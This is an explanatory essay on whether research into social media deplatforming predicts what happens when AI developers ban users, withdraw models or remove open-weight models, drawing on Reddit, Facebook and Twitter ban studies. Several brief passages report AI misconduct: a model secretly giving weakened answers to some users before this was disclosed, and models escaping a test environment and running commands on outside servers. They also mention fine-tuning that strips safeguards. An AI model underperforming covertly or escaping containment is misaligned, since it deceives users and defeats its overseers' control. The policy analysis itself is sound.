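# Deplatforming as a precedent for AI access restrictions: where banned users and models go

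## Deplatforming and AI access restrictions: what each removes

Deplatforming is the permanent or temporary removal of a person, community or entire site from an online service. Social media companies have used it against extremist forums, conspiracy movements and well-known individuals, and researchers have tracked where many of those people went next. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now take similar steps. They close the accounts of people who misuse a chatbot, refuse customers from certain countries and occasionally switch off a model, while sites that host AI models for download remove some of them. These are all access restrictions, meaning steps that cut off use of an AI model. The social media research provides evidence of what people do after a service shuts them out. How far that evidence applies to AI depends first on what each kind of removal takes away.

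### What a social media ban takes away

Researchers define deplatforming differently. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), a review of countermeasures, limits the term to removing, banning or suspending a user from a social media platform. *No Easy Way Out* (2023), a study of efforts to suppress an extremist forum, applies it to blocking or restricting individuals or groups from any online service on the grounds that they broke the law or the service's rules. Under the second definition, an AI company that closes a fraudster's account has deplatformed someone. Two acts can both count as deplatforming and still have quite different effects.

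*The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) says that removing malicious accounts protects other users and limits the spread of harmful material. Platforms funded by advertising also have a commercial motive, because advertisers do not want their products next to abuse. Both benefits go to the site that imposes the ban. Displacement occurs when harm moves elsewhere after a restriction instead of stopping. *No Easy Way Out* notes that banned groups can regroup on smaller websites or messaging services.

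Reddit, a discussion site divided into user-run forums called subreddits, shows most clearly what a community loses. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) describes two sanctions that Reddit applies to whole communities. A quarantined subreddit disappears from the site's search results and front page, and anyone who visits it directly sees a warning screen, but its members can keep talking. A ban makes the subreddit inaccessible and removes everything its members posted there. Reddit often quarantines a subreddit first, as a warning to reform.

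A quarantine therefore reduces a community's audience and its supply of newcomers, and a ban also removes the place where members meet. Newcomers matter because members of any forum drift away over time, so a forum that strangers can no longer find by chance will shrink even if nobody leaves in protest. To measure this loss, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted the usernames that appeared for the first time each day, alongside the number of posts and active users.

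A community ban does not remove the community's members, who can join other forums on Reddit or leave for another service. Researchers measure this move to another service, called migration, by how many users go and how active they are once they arrive. The destination is often a fringe platform (a social site with looser rules than the large ones) or a site built by the community's own organisers, as happened with the subreddits r/The_Donald and r/Incels.

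A single famous person who is banned mainly loses their audience. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) examined 165 removals of 101 influencers and found that online attention toward them fell overall. Attention may not fall immediately, and a poorly handled ban can backfire for a while. *How can we combat online misinformation?* cites one influencer whose mentions on Facebook rose by 84% in the week after his account was removed. It also notes that in 2019 Facebook announced the removal of two far-right figures before carrying it out, which gave them time to direct their followers elsewhere.

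Most of this evidence exists because deplatformed users kept posting in public. Researchers can look for the same username on the old site and the new one, and can use a classifier to give comments a toxicity score, an estimate of how likely readers are to find a comment rude or hostile. They can also look for spillover, the harmful behaviour that users of a fringe platform bring back to the site that banned their community. Matching usernames misses anyone who changes names, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose communities that had moved to public websites partly because studying scattered private channels would have raised further technical and ethical problems.

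### How people reach an AI model

A trained AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it responds to an input. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy report on the release of advanced models, explains that the weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who has them can reuse or adapt it. Whether a developer can take a model away from someone depends largely on whether the weights ever left the developer's control.

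A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises. Users send requests through an app, a website or an API (the interface through which other software calls the model) and receive answers, but never the weights. Because every request passes through these servers, the operator can monitor traffic, limit its rate, check who is asking and block a user at any time, as *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out.

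Some developers inspect requests as they arrive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous cybersecurity work and stop the model from responding. When they block a request to Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, an older model answers instead. Anthropic also keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Classifiers still miss some harmful requests and block many harmless ones, and someone with a stolen API key can use a model under a customer's name.

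A developer's view of conversations with its model is also private. On a public forum, moderators, researchers and ordinary visitors can read largely the same posts. Outsiders have no such access to conversations with a closed model, and they usually learn about misuse only when the developer chooses to publish something.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. After release, neither the company nor a government can take the files back, according to *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, an AFP report on eNCA. CFG likewise writes that such models "come with no undo button".

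Someone who has a model's files may still be unable to run it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish running a model on one's own hardware, renting machines in the cloud, and paying another organisation to host and run it. They estimated in early 2025 that the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 needed at least eight specialised chips, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. A much smaller model derived from the work of the Chinese developer DeepSeek could run on a personal computer. Cost therefore keeps some people from using the strongest open models, but it restricts university departments as much as criminals. A copy that runs locally is also difficult or impossible for anyone else to monitor.

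Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. It takes far less data and computing power than building a model from scratch. Most of its uses are ordinary, such as teaching a model the vocabulary of a trade. It can also weaken a model's safeguards, and CFG warns that users sometimes do this by accident.

An altered model is an open-weight model that someone has changed so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of who makes and distributes such models, identified 3,471 originals published on the site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. It found that other users had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average.

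Model hosts are sites that store models for download, such as Hugging Face and Civitai, which specialises in image generation. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) treat these sites as a new form of user-generated content platform, because members of the public upload the models much as they upload videos elsewhere.

An inference host runs models on its own machines for paying users, so they need neither the model files nor the hardware. Like a developer, it can choose to monitor its customers and turn them away. Venice.ai, a commercial service that 10a Labs profiled, offered 144 models, including several it sold as uncensored. A sheltering host is any platform, model host or inference host that accepts what others have banned, whether out of principle, for money or through inattention.

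An agent is a model connected to software that lets it carry out multi-step tasks using tools and stored credentials, such as an email password or a key to a company's code. Restricting the model also stops the agent's work, but the owner keeps the software and may be able to connect it to a different model.

### Four restrictions behind one word

In AI, "ban" can mean at least four different things. The most common is an account ban, which removes one user and leaves the model running for everyone else. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. In the same months it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about one for every thirty appeals. Because one person may hold several accounts, the total may exceed the number of people banned. It also does not separate threat actors (people or groups who use a service for crime, espionage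 or covert influence) from customers who broke a lesser term of service.

A regional block applies because of where customers are or who owns them, even if they have done nothing wrong. Anthropic already refused service in China and some other places, but companies from those places kept using its models through subsidiaries incorporated abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the block to any company more than half owned by firms headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the company operates (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes how Anthropic stepped up detection in July 2026 after reports that Ant Group and ByteDance still had access by indirect routes.

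When a developer withdraws a model, even users who have broken no rules lose access. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had barred Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, to foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers on 12 June 2026, restoring access on 1 July. Soon afterwards, eNCA reports, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for its model GPT-5.6. Bans on established online communities have no real equivalent to this arrangement, which keeps people out before they have used the model at all.

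The last kind of restriction is the removal of a model file from the site that hosts it. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked access to GPT-4chan, a text model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned on more than 130 million posts from a message board notorious for hate speech. Kilcher had used it to run a chatbot that posted on the board over 30,000 times. According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive offered to keep the model online with more warnings and without the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. Staff later decided to block it completely, but until then any visitor could have downloaded it with a click.

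One user objected to the decision because "a model is a tool" with legitimate uses, such as research into detecting toxic speech. Gorwa and Veale agree that models are tools, but think this makes the problem both more worrying and more difficult. A hateful post does harm when somebody reads it, and deleting the post ends that. But anyone with a copy of a model can keep using it to produce new text or images, and can connect it to automated systems that spread the output.

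### The two cases side by side

AI access restrictions need two columns here because a developer can refuse to run a closed model for someone, while a host that removes an open-weight model only stops supplying it.

| | Community banned from a social site | User cut off from a closed model | Open-weight model removed from a model host |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the restriction removes** | A meeting place, past posts, an audience and a supply of newcomers | Use of one model, or of all of a developer's models | One place to download the files |
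| **Who can move** | Members, singly or as a group behind their organisers | Each user alone, along with any agents they run | Anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere |
| **What they need at the destination** | A site that will accept them, and enough other members to make it worth visiting | Another model good enough for the task, and the means to pay for it or run it | Storage for the files, and hardware or an inference host to run them |
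| **Who can still observe them** | Researchers and the public, if the new site is open; hardly anyone in private channels | The next developer or inference host; probably nobody if the new model runs locally | Model hosts can see uploads and downloads, but not use on private machines |
| **Whether anyone can undo the removal** | The site can readmit the community but cannot make its members return | Yes: the developer can restore the account or the model | The host can list the model again; nobody can recall the copies already made |

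A new forum is worth little to the first person who joins, so members of a banned community depend on one another when they move. Someone who loses access to a closed model instead faces a capability gap, the difference in ability between that model and the best one still available to them. The gap may be wide or negligible, and it can change with the next release of an open-weight model. The social media studies measured what happened to people who had lost a meeting place and an audience. It is unclear whether their findings on size, toxicity and spillover also predict what happens when people lose a tool, or when the tool is one they can copy.

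## Three views on whether the precedent holds

Hardly anyone writing about AI has asked this question directly. Gorwa and Veale come closest. They apply concepts from the study of social media moderation to model hosts, and in one passage consider what might happen to a host that refused to moderate anything. Its opponents could pressure the companies that keep it online and process its payments, until people could reach it only through the anonymity network Tor. Gorwa and Veale compare this with the treatment of Kiwi Farms, the harassment forum whose suppression *No Easy Way Out* examined. The comparison is brief and covers only the host, not its users.

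Other writers on AI prefer different precedents. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, compares open-weight models to the encryption software that the US government tried and failed to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, draw on campaigns against digital piracy. Nobody appears to have examined the comparison with deplatforming at length. The three positions below therefore take their arguments from AI policy writers and most of their measurements from social media researchers. Several of the AI writers hold parts of more than one position.

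### Restriction displaces harm

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, gives the fullest version of the displacement argument. Gomes assumes that people will still want a capable model after their access is restricted. They can turn to alternatives, such as an open-weight model or a foreign provider, that usually have less oversight than the service they lost. Gomes concludes that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may make AI use harder to see but not proportionally safer.

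Some of the displaced demand would become "shadow AI", tools people use without the approval of whoever is responsible for them. The rest would go to foreign cloud companies or to AI providers outside Western regulation. Gomes is particularly concerned about poorer countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. For most of the others, an open-weight model is the most realistic way to have AI they control.

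The evidence for displacement is mostly indirect. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. This shows that determined buyers looked for another route, but not how many others gave up. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Their employers could no longer monitor this use, but if the employees were using ChatGPT or Claude, the developer could still watch for misuse and close their accounts. Neither example involves anyone whom a developer banned for doing harm.

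Gomes also argues that restricting open weights misses part of the problem. In 2024 researchers showed that a small amount of fine-tuning, at trivial cost, could undo the safeguards of both a closed model and an open-weight one. This was possible with the closed model because its developer sold fine-tuning as a service. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a developer that sells fine-tuning can inspect what customers submit and stop offering the service, and nobody can do that for weights that someone else has downloaded.

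*The Open-Weight Paradox* accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but argues that the benefit depends on what people can use instead. Gomes expects that if governments subsidised access to monitored cloud services, more activity would stay where auditors could see it, but people determined to avoid oversight would still leave. That is a large concession for account bans, because those are the people they target. Gomes would rather build controls into the chips that run AI.

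In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Andrew Ng (2026) worries about customers who have done nothing wrong. Ng, a computer scientist formerly at Google Brain, wrote this open letter shortly after Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had already barred customers from using the model to develop competing language models. At first it secretly weakened the model's answers to people doing such work, and it began disclosing the practice only after protests. The Commerce Department's order followed. Ng took both episodes as proof that a company or a government could quickly cut off technology that others relied on, and he expected them to invest in replacements that nobody could switch off.

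Wei and Yang (2025) raise a similar possibility in *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites*. They note that removing a prominent user reduces harmful content on the site but may also prompt ordinary users who weren't banned to go elsewhere.

Ng admits that the replacements may not succeed, since the most capable models are hard to train. R Street's *Model Panic*, a commentary from a free-market think tank in Washington, points to one candidate. On 13 June, the day after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline, the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM 5.2, which came within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. Zhipu must have trained GLM 5.2 before the suspension, so the restriction cannot have led to its development. But the restriction did make that week a good time for Zhipu to look for customers.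 Zhipu's founder publicly lamented the sudden loss of access to American models.

A 2007 US rule that limited certain exports to China provides better evidence for Ng's point. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites research that found imports of the controlled goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. Such a restriction can therefore work for a while and still strengthen the alternatives.

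Stout adds that restrictions can take tools away from defenders. A subscription to a leading model costs $200 a month, which is far too expensive for protecting billions of devices. Open-weight models that run locally may be the only affordable way to detect phishing or review security logs on that scale. This is a good reason not to restrict open-weight models, but it matters much less for account bans, except when a developer bans a legitimate security researcher by mistake.

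### Friction reduces harm

The case for controlled access goes back to Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022). Under structured access, a developer lets people use a model without giving them a copy. Limits on use determine what they may do with the model, and limits on modification stop them from altering or reverse-engineering it to escape those rules. Both depend on the developer keeping the weights private. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane presents the approach as a way out of a dilemma for laboratories whose models have a broad range of capabilities, since publishing such a model releases all of its capabilities.

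Shevlane aimed to prevent dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible while preserving access to safe ones. By that standard, a restriction can succeed even if a few skilled people get round it, because the capabilities would still not be widely accessible.

The friction argument extends this reasoning to bans. Most people who misuse a service will put only limited effort into it. Moving elsewhere takes time or money or means using a worse service, and on social media it also means losing an audience. The developer also learns from the offenders it catches. A ban can therefore reduce total harm even though a determined person can usually find another way.

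Kamachee and colleagues make this case about AI-generated sexual images and videos of people who have not consented. They reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards on the next model are pointless because anyone can already download a capable one. Many of the perpetrators are teenagers with few technical skills, who may give up if the tools take effort to find. Kamachee and colleagues cite research finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find pirated copies.

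The piracy comparison is a little too favourable, because someone who cannot find a pirated film can buy the real one. There is no lawful version of a fake nude of a classmate, so friction has to make the person seeking one give up altogether. Whether it does depends partly on how many people persist after a ban, which researchers have measured in some detail for online communities.

Stout opposes bans on open weights but still wants companies to police access to the models they run, since they can observe new accounts, payment details and patterns of queries long before a regulator could. Companies with this information may still fail to stop abuse in time. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

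OpenAI uses its bans to expose the operations behind the banned accounts. In June 2026, its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of banned accounts, probably Chinese in origin, one of which had generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. In August, its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* explained how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts had led to a much larger operation. The organisers had built a website of copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign seems to have reached relatively few people.

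In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian operation built around a sham think tank. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and OpenAI rarely saw them produce material for the campaign itself. OpenAI could read these internal reports, whereas a social network would have seen only what the operation published. OpenAI also shared information on the case with the authorities.

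This is strong evidence for the value of monitoring but weaker evidence for bans, because OpenAI gathered the information while the operators still had access and could gather no more from their accounts after closing them. OpenAI does not offer its services in Russia, and the operators had already got round that restriction by using VPNs to disguise their location. Their effort suggests they thought ChatGPT was better or more convenient than the alternatives, in which case losing it would have hindered them at least somewhat. But a list of closed accounts does not show what the operators did next.

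Friction also depends on whether the developer is willing to impose it. In late December 2025, people began using the image-editing feature of Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of others without consent. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 such images in one hour. xAI had the technical means to block those requests from the start.

Shevlane anticipated the objection that controlled access concentrates power in developers, and Ng's letter gives a concrete example of what critics feared. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a milder approach that gives defenders access first. It warns of a real danger that blanket or permanent restrictions would increase centralisation and leave society less resilient.

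### The precedent misleads

A banned community has to gather again before it can do much, but a copied model works just as well after a ban as before, no matter how many people run it. If this is right, the shrinking of some communities after they moved is weak evidence about what happens to models. The decision that matters is then whether to publish the weights, because a later ban affects only people who do not yet have a copy.

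No single author makes the release argument in quite this form, but writers on AI have supplied its premises. Released models are hard to recall and monitor, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that people who hold the weights can switch off any separate safety filter. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an online forum post, says that restricting bad actors is a workable defence for a closed model such as Claude, but that with open models they "have access by default".

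Flaws are also harder to repair in open-weight models. When the operator of a closed model fixes a flaw, every user gets the fix. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that users of an open-weight model get it only if the developers who build on that model adopt it. Developers who intend to publish weights therefore have to set their safety margin differently before release, because they will have few controls afterwards.

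Even the prospect of a ban can encourage copying. Gorwa and Veale quote a Civitai user who reacted to stricter rules in 2023 by spending an hour downloading models of celebrities before the site could remove them. Facebook's advance notice in 2019 only gave followers time to move, whereas the Civitai user got copies of the models to keep permanently.

The best evidence that release decisions shape later misuse comes from image generators. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, on web data that included pornography. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, the company filtered pornography out. For SDXL, released in July 2023, it appears to have gone back to including it. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual images made with each generation and found more than 179,000 results for the first, 128 for the second and at least 300,000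 for SDXL.

These figures do not show that filtering reduced the total number of such images. Kamachee and colleagues allow that changes in the models' design or in users' preferences may explain part of the difference. Filtering made version 2.0 nearly useless for making such images, but people could keep using version 1, which nobody could withdraw. One Reddit user recalled that the community had abandoned the newer model because it could not generate sexual content.

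CFG's tiered approach follows from this reasoning. CFG wants the openness of a release to depend on evidence that the model is safe, rather than on ideology or commercial pressure. It also recognises that this approach faces a serious obstacle, because one company can publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

The release of gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open-weight language model in more than five years, illustrates the difficulty. Before publishing it in August 2025, OpenAI tested how much it could help someone create a biological threat. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting. Open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. OpenAI concluded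 that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

OpenAI was in effect judging marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This test is sensible for a single decision but less reassuring over a series of releases. Each developer can use the previous model as its baseline, so small increases can add up to a large one that nobody would have approved at once.

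Withholding open models also has drawbacks. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies rent essential technology from a few companies and cannot inspect or adapt it. People who have a model's weights can look for hidden flaws, adjust the model to local needs and keep confidential data away from its developer. By August 2025, people had shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. The essay concedes that developers of closed models can monitor use and suspend abusers. It still recommends allowing powerful open models by default and restricting them only when there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce.

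The same essay claimed that even the best models gave malicious users only a negligible advantage. That is harder to defend now because, according to Stout, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment by combining several previously unknown software flaws, and had then run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Stout does not see this as a reason to restrict open models, arguing that laboratories that struggle to contain their own systems should fix that before asking for limits on everyone else's.

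Some sources take a middle position. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but would give their developers the same duty to reduce risk that developers of closed models have. Kamachee and colleagues also want stronger safeguards on open-weight models without banning powerful ones.

### Six questions that divide them

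These writers disagree partly because they have different users in mind. Kamachee and colleagues are often thinking of a teenager with a classmate's photograph, OpenAI of a professional propagandist, and Ng of a foreign government that could lose access through no fault of its own. The same restriction might stop the teenager, barely delay the propagandist, and lead the government to pay for a rival model. The rest of the disagreement is over questions of fact, to which the three arguments imply different answers.

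| Question | If restriction displaces harm | If friction reduces harm | If the precedent misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How many people move after a ban?** | Most of those who matter, and some bystanders | A minority, with many giving up | The number matters little, since one person with a copy can supply everyone else |
| **Do those who move get worse?** | Yes, because fewer people are watching or objecting | Perhaps, but they reach fewer people | The closer parallel is whether others alter the model further |
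| **Where do banned AI users go?** | To local models and services that do not monitor them | To another monitored service, to a new account, or nowhere | To open-weight models that were available all along |
| **What does copying add?** | It makes restrictions on open weights largely futile | It helps skilled users more than casual ones | It removes the need to rebuild anything |
| **How much capability do they lose?** | Little, and less with each new open-weight release | Enough to make their work slower or worse | It depends on the best model that anyone has already released |
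| **Can anyone reach the hosts that take them in?** | Pressure sends them to another country | Yes, through the companies that provide payments and servers | Only partly, since private copies need no host |

Researchers have studied the first two questions on social media for years. Evidence on the others is newer, and some of it comes from companies with a stake in the answers.

The answers also affect one another. Even if only one banned user in twenty moves elsewhere, the ban can fail if that person was responsible for most of the harm or publishes an altered model that the other nineteen can download. Where people go matters less if the models they find there are much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, so someone who loses access to a closed model may regain much of its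 ability by waiting for open-weight models to catch up.

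## How much of a banned community survives the move

### What Reddit's bans did to people who stayed

In the summer of 2015 Reddit closed several subreddits under a new anti-harassment policy. One, r/fatpeoplehate, had over 150,000 subscribers and was devoted to ridiculing photographs of overweight people. Another, with over 20,000 subscribers, was devoted to racist abuse of Black Americans. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) tracked 22,211 users of the first forum and 3,347 of the second. People also leave Reddit for other reasons, so the researchers paired each of these users with someone from similar forums whose account had a similar age, number of posts and score from other users' votes.

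After the ban, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate users stopped posting anywhere on Reddit, compared with 10% of a comparison group. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%, but 21% of its users deleted their accounts, compared with 13% of its comparison group. Most members of both forums stayed on Reddit.

Those who stayed posted less than before. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (Saleem and Ruths, 2018) also found that r/fatpeoplehate users commented less after the ban. But Chandrasekharan and colleagues saw a similar decline in the comparison group and did not attribute it to the bans. That July, moderators had shut 2,278 subreddits to protest the firing of a Reddit employee, and activity fell across the site.

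The best-known result is a drop in hateful language. Chandrasekharan and colleagues compiled lists of hateful words typical of each forum and counted how often its former users wrote them anywhere on Reddit. Relative to the comparison groups, use of these words fell by 91% among r/fatpeoplehate users and by 81% among users of the racist forum.

These figures are less impressive than they look because the earlier research included posts in the banned forums themselves, as Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) point out in *Can hate speech be banned online?* Someone who had used slurs only in r/fatpeoplehate would show a fall of 100% without changing how they behaved anywhere else. A better test is whether hateful language changed in the places these users went next. Chandrasekharan and colleagues identified 1,201 subreddits where former r/fatpeoplehate users at least doubled their posting, and 275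 for the racist forum. They found no significant change in hateful language there among either the new arrivals or existing members.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko studied a much larger purge, on 29 June 2020, when Reddit banned about 2,000 subreddits at once but left their users' accounts open. They analysed nearly all of that year's public comments outside the banned forums and found that affected users wrote about 20% fewer slurs there. Most of the drop remained when they compared people commenting in the same discussion, so users moving to politer forums was not the main cause. Their list of slurs would miss new code words, but the ban was so sudden that people had little time to agree on any.

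These users left Reddit at about the same rate as everyone else. That differs from 2015, perhaps partly because Di Lizia and Shevchenko counted anyone who had commented even once in a banned forum, whereas Chandrasekharan and colleagues required at least five posts. The most committed users commented about 5% more elsewhere on Reddit according to the detailed results, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 10%. The increase came from users of left-wing forums, who may have found it easier to replace the forums they had lost.

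This evidence is good news for Reddit, but it does not cover what its former users did on other sites. Chandrasekharan and colleagues noted that 1,536 r/fatpeoplehate usernames also appeared on Voat, a fringe platform, and wrote that Reddit had in a sense made these people "someone else's problem". They doubted that the bans had made the internet as a whole less hateful.

### Removing the leaders from Facebook and Twitter

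A site can also remove a group's organisers and leave its audience in place. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, studied six times Facebook did this to organisations it had banned for promoting hate, each time removing several hundred core members at once. Both researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, so they had data on what people viewed as well as what they posted.

Thomas and Wahedi followed 26,359 people who had seen or interacted with the removed members' posts. Because Facebook acted against the groups at different times, they could compare an audience that had just lost its leaders with one that had not yet lost them. Before the removals, people in these audiences saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day, as measured by Facebook's own classifier. Afterwards they saw nearly half a post fewer a day, a drop of about 10%. The drop remained when Thomas and Wahedi excluded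 everything the removed members had written.

After the removals, the people who had viewed the most of the organisations' posts at first saw and wrote more hateful material and interacted more with others in the same audience. Within two months this backlash had reversed, and they too were below their earlier level. Researchers who stopped measuring after a few weeks could easily have concluded that the removals had failed with these followers.

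Thomas and Wahedi could not observe activity on other platforms. They argue that if devoted followers had found the organisations elsewhere straight away, the followers' activity on Facebook would have dropped immediately instead of rising. This is plausible, but people can use two sites at once. The later decline could mean that the followers had lost interest, or that they had finally found the organisations on another platform.

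After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 500,000 users matched to American voter records and found that the circulation of links to known sources of misinformation dropped sharply among them.

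Part of this drop was inevitable, because the banned accounts could no longer post and nobody could reshare them. But according to UC Riverside's *Jan. 6, 2021 Insurrection at the Capitol* (2024), panel members who followed at least one banned account also went from sharing more misinformation links than others in the panel to sharing fewer on average than the panel as a whole after the removals. Many people whom Twitter had not banned also left. The panel had included about 650 users who shared material from the QAnon conspiracy movement, and two weeks later only about 200 remained.

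McCabe and colleagues could not say how much of the change the bans had caused, because the bans coincided with the attack and enormous news coverage. Miller and Hendrix (2024) explain in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* that misinformation on Twitter subsided immediately after the 2016 election, but stayed relatively high after the 2020 election until the Capitol attack. The end of the election is therefore unlikely to explain the sudden drop in January, but the shock of the attack might explain some of it.

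*Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* examined a community of right-wing accounts that had included Donald Trump's. After the removals, the odds that a piece of content came from this community fell to about a seventh of what earlier data would have predicted, though part of that decline later reversed.

Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, told Miller and Hendrix that the Twitter results were based on strong methods but incomplete, because an increase in misinformation elsewhere might have offset the reduction on Twitter. He had already led two studies that followed people across sites.

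### Two communities that built their own sites

The first of these studies covers r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who described themselves as involuntarily celibate. Both had leaders who wanted to keep the group together. After Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald in June 2019, its moderators built a backup site and promoted it in pinned posts. In February 2020 Reddit stopped most members from posting, and they moved. The r/Incels move was more hurried. Reddit quarantined that forum in late October 2017 and banned it two weeks later. A core member then set up a new site, and others organised the migration through the chat service Discord.

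Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected every post made on each forum in the 120 days before members lost access and on its replacement site in the 120 days after, more than six million in total. They fitted one straight line to daily activity before the move and another to daily activity after it, then measured the gap between the lines on the day of the move. They excluded the 15 days on either side of the move because many people registered under new names when they arrived and looked like newcomers.

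This method, called regression discontinuity, separates a sudden drop from an existing trend. The table gives the level of each line on the day of the move, calculated from the published estimates.

| Daily measure | r/The_Donald on Reddit | Its new site | r/Incels on Reddit | Its new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomers** | 215 | 137 | 225 | 10 |
| **Posts** | 26,650 | 12,230 | 4,840 | 2,190 |
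| **Active users** | 7,590 | 2,820 | 960 | 180 |
| **Posts per active user** | 3.5 | 4.6 | about 6 | about 13 |

Each community kept slightly less than half of its daily posts. The Trump forum kept 37% of its daily users and the incel forum 19%. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues express these falls as a percentage of the average over the preceding months. By that measure, r/Incels lost 116% of its active users, because the forum had been growing so quickly that the drop was larger than its earlier average.

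Losing newcomers perhaps hurt r/Incels more than losing members. Its number of active users was rising by about four a day before the ban, but by only about one a day on the new site, which had no passing Reddit users to draw on. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that a platform that intends to ban a community should do so early, before the community has enough members to sustain its own site.

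Activity on the new Trump site climbed again, by about 120 posts a day, but most of that growth seems to reflect the news. Posting jumped after a police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and the upward trend disappeared when the researchers left out the period from that day onwards.

These figures may overstate what the communities lost. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed only one destination for each community, so they counted a member who moved to Gab or to another subreddit as gone. After Reddit banned r/Incels, an older subreddit, r/Braincels, reportedly became popular until Reddit banned it too. But these migrations were well organised, and a community without a prepared site or determined leaders might lose much more.

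### Why the remaining members looked busier

On both new sites, fewer people posted, but they posted more often. The average r/The_Donald user wrote 37 posts in the 120 days before the move, while the average user of the new site wrote 73 in the 120 days after it. For r/Incels, the average rose from 20 to 181. This could mean that the bans angered members into posting more, which would be worrying for anyone hoping that restrictions reduce harm.

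Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 users from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels who kept the same username after the move. These users had already been unusually active on Reddit, averaging 127 posts there for the r/The_Donald group and 320 for the r/Incels group. After the move, a typical user's posting fell by about 43% in the Trump community and about 31% in the incel one.

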